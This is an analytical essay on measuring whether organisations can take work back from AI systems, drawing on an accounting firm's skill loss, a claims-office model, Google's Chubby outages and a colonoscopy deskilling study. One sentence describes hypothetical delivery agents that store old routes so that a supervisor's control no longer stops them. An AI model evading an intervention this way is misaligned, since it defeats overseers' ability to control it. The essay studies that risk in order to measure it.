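# Measuring how reversible a deployment of AI remains

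## What has to be measured

The reversibility of an AI deployment is an organisation's ability to take back work it has given to an AI system, or to move that work to something else. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, or a bank that uses it to check transactions, may later want to do this because the supplier raises its price or withdraws the model, a regulator objects, the errors turn out worse than expected, or people decide that a machine should not do the job. Its ability to do so depends on facts that rarely come up in daily operation, such as who still knows how to do the work and how long a replacement would take to install.

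### Three kinds of reversion

A reversion moves work away from an AI system at a stated level of service, and the work can go to three places.

The work an AI does can go back to people only if there are enough staff who know the job and have the records and authority to do it. The main threat is skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of use, so any measure of reversibility has to include what people can do.

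An organization that wants to stop using a vendor's model can switch to another supplier. A bank may be able to do this even if none of its staff could do the task by hand. The difficulty depends on how much the bank has built around a single vendor's model, such as data formats, instructions, tests and contracts. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a proposal for financial firms, recommends putting an interface between the firm's software and the model so that the firm can replace the provider. This interface doesn't maintain staff skills, and it doesn't help if a regulator forbids automating the task at all.

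The work can also go back to an earlier version of the same system. This is usually the easiest of the three options, if someone has kept the old version and it still runs on current data. Going back fixes a bad update but leaves the organisation as dependent on the system as before.

### Undoing an action is a different problem

Most current technical work on "reversibility" examines single actions by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating software tools, and asks whether a person could undo them. This is a narrower question than whether a whole deployment can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 such tools into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read data to R4 for effects such as sending content to outsiders, where deleting the message later does not change who has read it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has three classes: actions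 that a user can fully undo, actions that a second action can offset (such as a mistaken notice followed by a cancellation), and irreversible actions such as a completed payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each whole task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which depends on the tools available for it. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to classical planning, a branch of AI in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state.

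An organisation can learn very little from these classifications about how reversible its deployment is. If an agent drafts letters for a benefits office, a clerk may be able to undo every edit, but after five years the office may have nobody left who can write the letters. Conversely, if a bank's clerks made irrevocable transfers by hand until last week, the bank can take that work back from an AI system tomorrow.

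One part of the work on actions does apply to deployments. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the prior state, someone must already have the power to write that state back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They note that an audit log can meet only the first condition. Something similar seems true of organisations, where a manual may record how clerks used to do a job that no current employee could do.

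### Task, service level, time and conditions

An assessor has to specify four things before judging whether an AI deployment can be reversed. Suppose an insurer's AI system settles 1,000 claims a day, and the ten remaining claims handlers can each settle 20 a day by hand.

The insurer can revert today if the task is only the 150 disputed injury claims, but not if it is all claims, unless it accepts a lower service level and settles only the most urgent fifth. The answer might change again if the insurer had a year to recruit and train staff, and it might also depend on whether the exit is planned. In a planned exit, the AI system keeps working while new staff learn alongside it, but after a sudden loss, 800 claims a day start piling up immediately.

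Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, build most of this into a definition for groups of AI agents. They count an intervention as feasible only if, within a declared response budget, it keeps the chance of a prohibited effect below a ceiling $\epsilon$ and useful service above a floor $u$. They observe that total shutdown meets any risk ceiling but fails any service floor above zero. An off switch therefore does not establish that a deployment is reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, study catastrophic risk and give a similar list of what an estimate of the chance of recovery needs: a set of tasks, a deployment configuration, an observation period and a criterion of success.

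Bank regulation has a precedent for the fourth item. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS2/21* (2021) sets out what the British regulator expects of banks and insurers that outsource work. According to a summary by the trade body UK Finance (2022), a firm's exit strategy must cover both planned and stressed exits. The summary also lists testing continuity plans against "impact tolerances", the limits a firm sets on disruption to an important service.

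### Four candidate measures

Time to revert runs from the decision to stop using the AI until the work again meets the stated level of service. Cost to revert covers one-off spending, extra running costs and losses from poor service over the same period. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests trials in which an organisation temporarily removes the AI tool to see whether work continues safely, or introduces controlled AI errors and times the return to acceptable performance. This is the most direct of the four measures of reversibility, but the figure is a guess until somebody has carried out or rehearsed a reversion.

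The unaided task share is the fraction of an organisation's tasks, weighted by volume or importance, that current staff can complete to standard without the AI. If staff can still do only two tasks, which make up 30 and 10 per cent of the volume, the share is 0.4. Weighting by importance could give a very different number for the same staff. The share depends on unaided performance, which is how accurately or quickly people do one task without the AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* treats rising assisted output alongside weakening unaided performance as a sign that fallback capacity is eroding.

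A third candidate is the knowledge that remains. Some of it is in documents, and some is tacit know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot. *AI Debris* (2026), an analysis of what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that organisations often expect old capabilities to return once they remove the system, but may instead find that skilled staff and tacit knowledge are gone. Documents are easy to count, but tacit knowledge is much harder to measure, and an organisation may discover that it is missing only when it tries to do the work.

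Switching cost is what a customer must spend or lose to move from one supplier to another. It includes new contracts, converted data, rewritten instructions and a period of worse results while staff adjust. It gives almost no information about how hard it would be to return to human work.

Each of these can be declared or demonstrated. A declared measure is a score based on what an organisation says about itself, while a demonstrated measure comes from a test or event in which people used the capability. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which jobs to keep human, uses a declared measure to score how far a role's judgement can be written down. A 1–5 rating of the expert judgement required makes up 40 per cent of the score, the rarity of exceptions 30 per cent, and a 1–5 rating of documentation the remaining 30 per cent. Raising the documentation rating from 2 to 4 adds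 0.12 to a score that cannot exceed 1, even if the documentation itself has not improved.

Waghmare and Sufi show how much declared reversibility can differ from actual reversibility, even for something as small as a tool call. They describe reversibility as a "declared recovery contract". All 738 of their rule checks passed, but they derived the expected answers from the same declared rules, so the result shows only that the software applied its rules correctly. When they ran recovery procedures on real tools, they found an exception: the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, did not restore everything if a merge was pending. *The AI Resilience Gap* makes a similar point about firms, calling a fallback "fictional" if the manual process it assumes has deteriorated. It counts human oversight as a control only if the human path has staff who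 remain competent without the AI and exercise that path often enough.

### How people give up the way back

None of this requires an AI system to misbehave. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour and thought, and that this link can weaken even while every AI system follows its specification. Competition is one driver, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight may fall behind one that does not. Another is what they call anticipatory disinvestment, where firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. If that is right, a skill may already be in decline when the AI arrives, and a baseline measured then would understate how much of the skill is lost.

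*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the process mathematically with two quantities, human capability $H$ and the rate of delegation $D$. Delegation grows whenever the AI is more capable than the person, and faster when others delegate too. Capability decays in proportion to delegation. Relearning depends on the factor $(H + 0.01)(1 - H)$, which is about 25 times smaller at zero capability than at one half, so people who have lost nearly everything recover very slowly at first. Each step towards that point can be a sensible choice. The model assumes these dynamics, so it cannot show that they occur in any actual workplace.

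*HAIF* (2026), a management framework for mixed teams of people and AI, raises a softer version of the worry. It asks that managers be able to reassign delegated work to people "without friction or stigma", because organisations under productivity pressure increase delegation to AI without later reducing it. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an organisation may then keep its legal authority and its access to the machines but have no workable alternative to leaving them on.

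Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they list the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create, and the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in law, policy and security, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They also call for early-warning signs of feedback loops and for research into tipping points.

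All but one of these describe how much people have handed over, or how AI affects them. Two companies that each leave 90 per cent of major decisions to AI would score the same, even if one has managers who rehearse taking those decisions back and the other has no such managers left. The indicator on democratic mechanisms comes nearest to measuring reversibility, since it concerns whether people can still change an outcome, but it doesn't test whether they can do the work without AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with the AI assistant Claude, gets closer in one respect, because its reliance scale ranges from users who function normally without the assistant to those who have difficulty functioning without it. But it concerns individuals, and the researchers infer dependence from conversations rather than by taking the assistant away.

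### What a way back is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied choices such as whether to develop a piece of land when nobody can restore it afterwards and the value of preserving it is uncertain. If better information is coming, an ordinary comparison of expected benefits undervalues keeping the choice open. Economists call the shortfall the option value (strictly, "quasi-option value").

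An invented example shows the size of the effect. A firm hands a job to an AI system. In the second year there is a 70 per cent chance that the system saves 100 and a 30 per cent chance that it loses 200, perhaps because hidden errors come to light. With no way back, the expected result for that year is $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 200 = 10$. If the firm can learn which case it is in and then take the work back at no gain or loss, the expected result is $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 0 = 70$. The way back is worth 60. In general terms it is

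$$E[\max(\text{continue}, \text{revert})] - \max(E[\text{continue}], E[\text{revert}]).$$

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this difference is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. The firm must, however, be able to learn which case it is in. If it never found out, it would carry on for the sake of the expected 10, and the option to reverse course would be worth nothing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a cost-benefit manual, states the general rule that delay gains nothing where the ignorance cannot be resolved. An organisation that cannot tell how well its AI performs therefore gets little from being able to replace it. The result applies most clearly to all-or-nothing choices, but delegation is often a matter of degree.

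Fisher's proof leaves out upkeep. If keeping enough people in practice costs 20, the firm in the example comes out 40 ahead; if it costs 80, the firm should let the ability go. The upkeep may be high. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models the share of cases that people must work themselves to hold their skill steady as

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ governs how fast skill fades, $\varphi$ how much people gain from checking the AI, and $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate. A more reliable AI raises the requirement, because its failures give people less practice. The calibrated shares are 0.75 for software development and audit and 0.92 for radiology, which would wipe out most of the saving from automation. They come from a model with assumed parameters and no observed departments, and a different value for one of those parameters brings radiology down to 0.67.

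A more basic objection is that independence from machines is not a goal in itself. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) holds that people can delegate some functions with little consequence, and that the capacities worth keeping depend on the role. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) adds that greater delegation can be worthwhile when it frees people to acquire more valuable expertise. Some work should never return to people. No office, for example, needs its staff to stay practiced at sorting junk email by hand. This objection seems right, so a low unaided task share is a problem only for tasks that someone has a reason to want back.

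### Tests of a good measure

A measure of reversibility has to fall when the actual ability to reverse the deployment falls. Routine performance figures are inadequate because they can stay high as that ability declines. In Han and Boyle's hypothetical example, a supervisor of delivery agents can close a region by withholding routes to it. The agents then learn to store old routes, so withholding new ones no longer stops deliveries, but throughput and compliance look as good as ever. Good results with AI assistance can also hide a decline in human skill, as appears to have happened with doctors who used AI in colonoscopy.

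A measure of reversibility should be hard to game, meaning hard to raise without making the deployment more reversible. Gaming becomes more likely once a regulator or a board rewards the score, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A drill announced in advance and run with the best people on shift would meet the definition of a demonstrated measure but still give a misleading result.

People must also be able to repeat the measurement with the same task, service level, time limit and conditions. Otherwise, a change in the score may only reflect a change in the test. Results go out of date as staff leave and suppliers replace models, so Han and Boyle suggest keeping a written record for each control that names the events that should trigger a new check.

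Finally, the measurement has to be cheap enough that the organisation keeps doing it, since the money comes out of the same 60 that being able to go back was worth. This is in tension with the other requirements. Withdrawing the AI from a whole department is the most convincing test but also the most expensive, while a questionnaire is cheap but proves very little. Having a few people do sampled tasks unaided falls somewhere between, though it can miss the failures of staffing and coordination that only appear when everyone loses the system at once.

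## Time and cost to revert, from an accounting firm's lost software to planned outages at Google

In 2015 an accounting firm in Finland switched off a program that had done part of its accountants' work for years. The accountants then had to do that work manually and found that they couldn't. The managers had wanted fewer computer systems and had not thought of the change as a return to manual work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, using interviews that began in November 2016, while the staff were still relearning the job. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added interviews up to 2020.

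### What the software did

The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and does outsourced accounting for other companies. Part of this is fixed-asset accounting, which means recording what a client paid for its buildings, vehicles and machines and writing down their value each year. It is hard in Finland because a company can write down an asset by different amounts in its accounts and on its tax return. Suppose a client writes €20,000 off a machine in its accounts but claims only €12,000 for tax. Somebody has to record the €8,000 difference and carry it forward. If nobody does, a mismatch builds up between the two sets of figures, and after a few years it is very difficult to find out where it began. The law and the tax office's guidance give little practical help, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

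The firm did much of this by hand until 2008, when it bought a specialised program that the later study calls FAMSyst. An accountant entered an asset's price and depreciation method, and FAMSyst calculated the write-downs for both the accounts and the tax return. It also allocated the differences between them and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. For cases likely to prompt a question from the tax office, the output included an answer, which one accountant said she just copied and pasted. The supplier updated the program whenever the law changed. FAMSyst seems to have been rule-based software that did not learn from data, so the case is only an analogy for AI. It is a fairly close one, because the program did skilled work well enough that the accountants stopped thinking about it.

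In 2015 the managers replaced both FAMSyst and the main accounting system with a single product that had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the calculations in Excel. They had asked for certain features beforehand but could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything FAMSyst did. The people planning the new system dropped the function that allocated the depreciation differences as a "luxury feature".

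### What the accountants could no longer do

For some months nothing seemed wrong. Then clients and the tax office began asking why figures in the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had allocated the differences. The 2018 paper puts the delay at two years, though one accountant remembered noticing the problem after one.

The accountants did not know that this task existed, which is a worse failure than being slow at a familiar one. "We kind of didn't even know," one of them said of what the program had been doing. On several occasions they also did not know how to calculate or report a write-down. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. Accountants in Finland can be legally responsible for the tax reports they file, and at least one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

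Length of service was a poor guide to who could work without the software. One accountant had been at the firm for 15 years and had done the work by hand before FAMSyst, but had lost much of the skill. Another had been there for eight years but had never learned the manual method, because she arrived at about the same time as the program. Only the first is a case of skill decay, but a personnel file would have shown both as experienced fixed-asset accountants.

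The firm's one precaution had been to make a single accountant the "key user", who attended outside training and taught the rest of the team what was new. This accountant disliked the decision to drop FAMSyst and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost its best-informed employee just when it needed that knowledge. A reversion plan that depends on particular people has to allow for the chance that they will leave because of the reversion.

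### How they got the work back

The firm first paid consultants from FAMSyst's supplier, who used an Excel model to trace the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. According to one accountant, this saved the firm from sanctions. The firm therefore still depended on the supplier whose product it had just stopped using. An organisation might have to revert because its supplier has gone out of business, and then this help would not be available.

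The accountants then compared their own calculations with the old program's records of long-standing clients, which they could still open offline. They also copied its report layout into Excel to work out the logic behind it. This was enough for the simpler cases. For the rest, they read the program's manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and worked through example cases in internal workshops. The firm sent them on Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time attendance was compulsory. They also wrote their own manuals for later use.

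Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report a clear upward trend in skills by the middle of 2017, between one and a half and two and a half years after the switch, depending on when in 2015 it took place. Because a rising trend does not show that the service had been restored, about two years is best read as a lower bound on the time to revert. That is a long time for a firm that did not need to hire anyone, had no contract dispute, and employed accountants who were qualified in the wider field.

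The total cost is hard to calculate. The firm paid for consultants and courses. One accountant who had mainly done basic bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets. Clients received wrong balance sheets and lost some confidence in the firm. The accountants' manager resented the decision but thought the team was now better able to notice a wrong number.

### Why nobody had noticed

FAMSyst hardly ever failed. Before 2008 the accountants had often discussed errors and unclear entries with the tax office, and they regularly learned from these discussions where their understanding was weak. The program removed the errors, so the discussions almost stopped. The accountants checked its reports only roughly, or not at all, and the reports contained no errors for them to find.

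The accountants had ways to keep up their skill but made little use of them. FAMSyst had a function that explained its calculations, but they rarely opened it. One accountant used to stop listening in training sessions about changes in the law because the program would apply the changes anyway. The managers encouraged outside training but did not require it, and they never assessed anyone's skills in fixed-asset work. They had no obvious reason to, since the team was getting more done with the same number of people.

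Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a pair of vicious circles. People can make a burdensome task easier by practising it or by handing it to software. Software brings relief much sooner, but that relief removes the reason to practise. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, which makes the software more attractive still. The second circle involves managers, who respond to good results by relaxing the rules meant to maintain skill. Because skill is hard to measure directly, the researchers suggest looking for earlier signs: whether staff know what steps the system carries out, keep their knowledge of the field current, and check the system's output. At this firm all three had weakened years before 2015, and a manager could have found that out by asking an accountant to explain one report.

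The evidence comes from one firm and mostly from memory, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before 2008 or during the FAMSyst years. The firm also changed its main accounting system at the same time, so some of the trouble may have come from learning a new product. The two publications differ on how long the firm had used the program, with over a decade in the first and seven years in the second. The case therefore cannot be used to estimate a rate of skill decay. It does show that reverting can take years for one modest task, and that the people doing the task may be the last to notice they have lost the skill.

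### Defining the time and the cost

An organisation that takes work back usually has to do four things. It must leave its contract with the supplier (and recover its data), hire people, train them, and restore the tools they need. Some of this can happen in parallel, so the time to revert is not the sum of the four but the length of the longest chain. People cannot train before they arrive, which gives

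$$T = \max\left(t_{\text{exit}},\ t_{\text{tools}},\ t_{\text{hire}} + t_{\text{train}}\right).$$

The chains depend on the job. If recruits can train only on the restored tools, $t_{\text{tools}} + t_{\text{train}}$ is also a chain. The accounting firm's experience suggests adding a step to find out what the system has been doing, which a plan is likely to omit. Nobody could fix the missing allocations until they knew about them.

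The cost to revert is the sum of its three parts over that time:

$$C = C_{\text{one-off}} + C_{\text{running}} + C_{\text{service}}.$$

One-off spending includes recruitment, training, consultants and new tools. Extra running costs are mostly wages, minus what the organisation saves by no longer paying for the AI. The last term covers late payments, errors, fines and lost customers.

### A claims office that has to hire

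Suppose the insurer from the previous section, which receives 1,000 claims a day, permanently loses its AI system. Before it bought the system, 50 people handled these claims, and each handled 20 a day. Ten of them still work there.

Those ten cover 20 per cent of the volume, so the office needs 40 more people. It can hire eight a month, so the last group arrives at the end of month five. Each group needs three months of training, so the office is back to 1,000 claims a day after $5 + 3 = 8$ months, unless the contract or the tools take longer.

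Meanwhile, the office falls 800 claims a day behind for the first four months. At 20 working days a month, that makes a backlog of 64,000. The first eight recruits then start work and reduce the daily shortfall to 640, and each later group reduces it by another 160. The next four months add 12,800, 9,600, 6,400 and 3,200 claims, which brings the backlog to 96,000.

All this assumes the ten people who stayed are as fast as they used to be. If they have spent years approving the AI's decisions, they may now manage only 12 claims a day each. The office would then cover 12 per cent of the volume on the first day. It would need 44 recruits who can each do 20 a day, so recovery would take nine months and the backlog would reach 110,400. If the ten get their old speed back after three months of practice, recovery still takes eight months and the backlog is 100,800.

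Other assumptions turn out to matter more:

| What changes | Service restored after | Backlog by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original case) | 8 months | 96,000 |
| The ten manage 12 claims a day throughout | 9 months | 110,400 |
| Two of the ten teach full time while there are trainees | 8 months | 101,600 |
| Training cannot start until the old tools are ready, after 4 months | 8 months | 115,200 |
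| The office can hire only 4 people a month | 13 months | 136,000 |
| Everyone, recruits included, manages 12 claims a day | 13 months | 142,400 |
| The AI keeps running until the recruits are ready | 8 months | 0 |

In this office, a 40 per cent loss of speed among the ten remaining staff adds only 15 per cent to the backlog, because most of the human capacity was lost when the other 40 people left. Had the office kept 40 of its 50 staff, the same loss of speed would have raised the backlog from 16,800 to 53,600 and the time to revert from five months to seven. Skill decay therefore matters most in organisations that have kept their staff and believe this makes them safe.

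Time and cost can also change independently. The delay in restoring tools leaves the time at eight months but adds a fifth to the backlog, because the early recruits have to wait. If the AI keeps running during a planned exit, the time is again eight months but no claim is late. An organisation that reports only a time to revert therefore doesn't show whether the change would be orderly or a crisis.

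The cost can be estimated with invented prices of €4,000 a month per employee and €10 per late claim, which covers interest, complaints and extra handling. The 40 recruits spend 120 person-months in training, which costs €480,000, and work another 80 person-months between the end of training and month eight, which costs €320,000. The late claims cost €960,000, more than half of the €1.76 million total. That total, before subtracting any saving on the AI, is well above €500,000, the upper limit of the reversal-cost field in *When Not to Automate*. It excludes the 40 salaries after month eight, which are the continuing cost of doing the work by hand.

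The time to revert also depends on what counts as "restored", and an organisation that can choose the definition after the event can choose which time to report. After eight months the office can handle each day's new claims, but 96,000 old ones are still waiting. If it takes claims in order of arrival, a new claimant waits 96 working days. Clearing the queue within a year would take 20 more people. The time to revert is eight months if the stated level of service is a number of claims per day, but much longer if it is a decision within two weeks.

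### Taking Chubby down on purpose

These figures are only as accurate as the estimates of hiring rates and working speeds behind them. An organization can replace those estimates with observations by switching the system off for a while. Google has done this for years with a piece of its own infrastructure, because it faced a problem similar to the accounting firm's.

Chubby is a lock service, which programs on different machines use to agree on, for example, which of them may change a shared record. Its global version has copies in several regions, so it very rarely fails. According to *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, this reliability led teams inside Google to build services that could not work without Chubby, assuming it would always be available. When it did go down, those services went down too, and many of the failures were visible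 to users.

Google's engineers decided that Chubby should meet its availability target but not greatly exceed it. If real failures have not brought availability below the target in a given quarter, they deliberately take the global service down. For comparison, Google gives a target of 99.95 per cent for another of its services, which allows about 65 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. A team that depends on Chubby without a fallback therefore finds out soon after creating the dependency, when it is presumably still easy to remove.

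The outages revealed how much other teams relied on Chubby, which no record of its performance could have shown. The better the service ran, the more those teams relied on it, and the fewer chances anyone had to notice. Google warns more generally that users build on the performance they actually get rather than the performance they were promised. That describes the accountants' reliance on FAMSyst quite well.

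The method needs changes before it can be applied to people. A program that cannot get a lock it needs fails within seconds, but a claims handler who loses an AI system for 65 minutes can answer email until it comes back. An outage therefore has to happen when the work is due and last longer than the work can wait. At the accounting firm, the managers would have learned very little from a week without FAMSyst unless somebody had to allocate the differences or fill in the tax forms that week.

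Another kind of drill leaves the system on. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose exercises that test whether people can recognise mistakes in an AI's advice. Because service continues, an organisation could run these drills more often. One planted error in a FAMSyst report would probably have exposed the accountants' habit of sending reports on unread. But an accountant who caught the error might still have been unable to produce the report in Excel.

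### Seventy-two hours without AI

A proposal published in 2026 applies switching off AI to whole institutions, with a chemical plant as its main example. Under the proposal, the plant should be able to prove that it can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with its current staff. The proposal suggests three measures: how long operators take to bring the process under safe manual control, the error rate without AI, and the share of staff who have taken part in drills with the AI off.

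Chemical plants already have safety systems that do not depend on AI and shut a unit down within seconds if pressure or temperature goes too high. The proposal is therefore about whether people can keep the plant producing safely without AI, which is much harder than stopping it. In current plants, AI mostly works on top of the ordinary controls, suggesting settings, sorting alarms and predicting faults. Without it, operators still have their instruments, emergency stops and written procedures, but they have to work out for themselves which of a flood of alarms matter and what the normal settings are.

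A plant that adopted the proposal would write down in advance what triggers a switch to manual operation, such as corrupted sensor data, settings that begin to oscillate, or an operator's sense that something is wrong. Operators at the console would have the authority to switch without waiting for a specialist team. The plant would set a target, such as stabilizing the unit within 30 minutes, and test it in simulations or controlled drills. Afterwards, the AI would return only as an adviser, while people kept running the unit and compared their decisions with its suggestions.

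The proposal presents a hypothetical exercise of this kind on a distillation column whose AI has been in use for three years. The participants expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes but find that it could take considerably longer. One junior operator realises that they have never run the column with the optimiser off. Because the scenario is invented, it is not evidence about any plant. The proposal also mentions a real field test in which Yokogawa and JSR let an AI system control a chemical unit for 35 days, but it reports no test that timed operators with the AI off.

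Hospitals come closer to a real example, although they rehearse losing their computer systems in general. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *When Technology Fails* (2017) describes an unplanned outage of several hours. A maternity nurse realised how much she relied on the central fetal monitoring system, because without it staff had to be in a room to know what was happening there. Three months later, in an exercise, about 250 leaders and information-system specialists discussed what they would do in a wider outage. A discussion can reveal gaps in a plan, but it cannot measure how long anything takes.

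Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage* describes another exercise, with 600 active participants and 30 evaluators and controllers across six hospitals and other parts of the organisation. These figures give some idea of the effort a serious drill takes. To judge whether the hospitals could manage without their systems, a regulator would need to know how long each task took and how many went wrong.

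Such preparation often reveals problems that are not technical. In *When systems go dark*, from Becker's Hospital Review, a leader from one of two health systems says that about 55 per cent of the gaps they found were in operations rather than IT, and concerned how people would work differently during an outage. If the same holds for AI, an IT department test that only confirms the old software still starts would miss more than half of what could go wrong.

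### Where the measure goes wrong

Most organisations that state a time to revert have probably estimated it without testing it. The claims office's eight months is such an estimate, and the table shows how easily it becomes thirteen. The hiring rate is probably its least reliable figure. An insurer knows how many people it can recruit in a normal month, but if a widely used AI supplier fails or withdraws its model, every insurer that relied on it will be looking for claims handlers at the same time, and no single firm can test how quickly it could hire under those conditions.

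A drill gives firmer numbers, but only for some of the inputs. Suppose the claims office switches its AI off for three working days. If the ten remaining staff settle 600 claims, they are still working at 20 a day each. If they settle 360, the office learns that its estimate is wrong, and about 2,500 claims are a few days late. That delay does much less harm than finding out during a real reversion. The drill would also show whether staff still have access to the old forms and the authority to approve a payment. It would not show how long hiring and training take, and those steps make up the eight months.

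A drill can also overstate how well an organisation would cope. People can work late for three days, and ten tired handlers doing 30 claims a day would make the first-day coverage look like 30 per cent. Knowing the date also gives the organisation time to prepare, as well as to choose who is on shift. The participants in Operation Unplugged had more than four months, during which they printed phone and fax numbers and made backup copies of patient records. Such preparation is worthwhile, and hospitals have good reason not to surprise their staff in ways that could harm patients. But the drill then measures how a hospital copes after four months of preparation, rather than on an ordinary day, as in a real outage.

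The share of staff who have taken part in drills is the easiest of the 72-hour proposal's three measures to raise without improving ability, because staff only have to attend. The accountants who stopped listening in training sessions would still have counted. Time to safe manual control and the error rate are much better measures because someone has to run the plant to measure them. But both depend on what goes wrong during the test, so each year's test has to include problems of similar difficulty.

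The test's most serious limitation is its length. Seventy-two hours is reasonable for a cyberattack or a failed data centre, after which the AI comes back. An organisation that reverts permanently still has to cope in month six, when the overtime has stopped, some of the experienced people have left and the first recruits have only recently started work. Some errors also take months to appear. The accounting firm might well have passed a 72-hour test in 2015, because its staff were at their desks with Excel open and it was months before a client or the tax office asked about the missing entries.

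## Unaided error detection in colonoscopy and a proposed test of it

The Finnish accounting firm had no figures on how well its accountants worked without FAMSyst. Colonoscopy is one of the few jobs for which such figures exist. A doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for polyps, which are small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the examination. AI systems now help by drawing a box around anything in the camera picture that looks like a polyp.

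The usual statistic for this work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. A clinic that sometimes works with the AI off can measure unaided performance from its ordinary records by calculating the rate for those examinations alone.

### Four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, made this calculation for four centres in Poland that were taking part in a trial of AI in colonoscopy. Each centre installed the same Olympus system between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

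The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the installation with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the installation, when the doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The rate fell at all four centres, but most at the two that had started highest, including a drop of 12.1 points from 39.7 per cent at one of them. Part of the fall there may be regression to the mean, since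 more ordinary months tend to follow unusually good ones.

The doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 per cent of examinations on the days with AI. A clinic that had started measuring only after the installation would have compared this with the 22.4 per cent rate on days without AI and concluded that the AI was helping. It would not have known that the same doctors had reached 28.4 per cent in the autumn, before the installation, though the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, if the doctors in the comparison groups were also using AI on other patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies that nobody can tell without examining how each trial was run.

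### Other explanations for the fall

A comment in the same journal called the study the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects the published objections to the study: the patients in the two periods differed, the study has no withdrawal times, it covers only 19 doctors, and its secondary outcomes did not fall significantly.

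Men made up 45.4 per cent of patients in the second period, up from 38.0 per cent in the first, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Men have more adenomas than women, so the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate. The lower age should have reduced it, because doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8 per cent of younger ones. But for age alone to explain a six-point fall, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 points, far more than a three-year change in the median suggests. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the AI was introduced, almost the same as without the adjustment.

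Their adjustment for why patients had come was much weaker. The records gave no reason for 37 per cent of the examinations, and the analysis only separated patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, from everyone else. Poland had also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The mix of patients may therefore have changed in ways the records do not capture, and Zhou thinks some distortion of this kind is likely. The rise does not show that the doctors were busier, because the screening patients were no longer coming.

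Withdrawal time is the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. A doctor who hurries will miss adenomas that he or she is able to recognise. Budzyń and colleagues list the lack of withdrawal times as a limitation of their study. If the doctors did speed up, there are at least two possible reasons, a change in the schedule or a habit of relying on the AI, and we cannot distinguish them from the study's data.

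Margondai and colleagues find the secondary outcomes difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This seems the weakest of the objections. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which is also a drop of about a fifth. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.071) because the number varies so much from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but the study was too small to estimate them precisely, and the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

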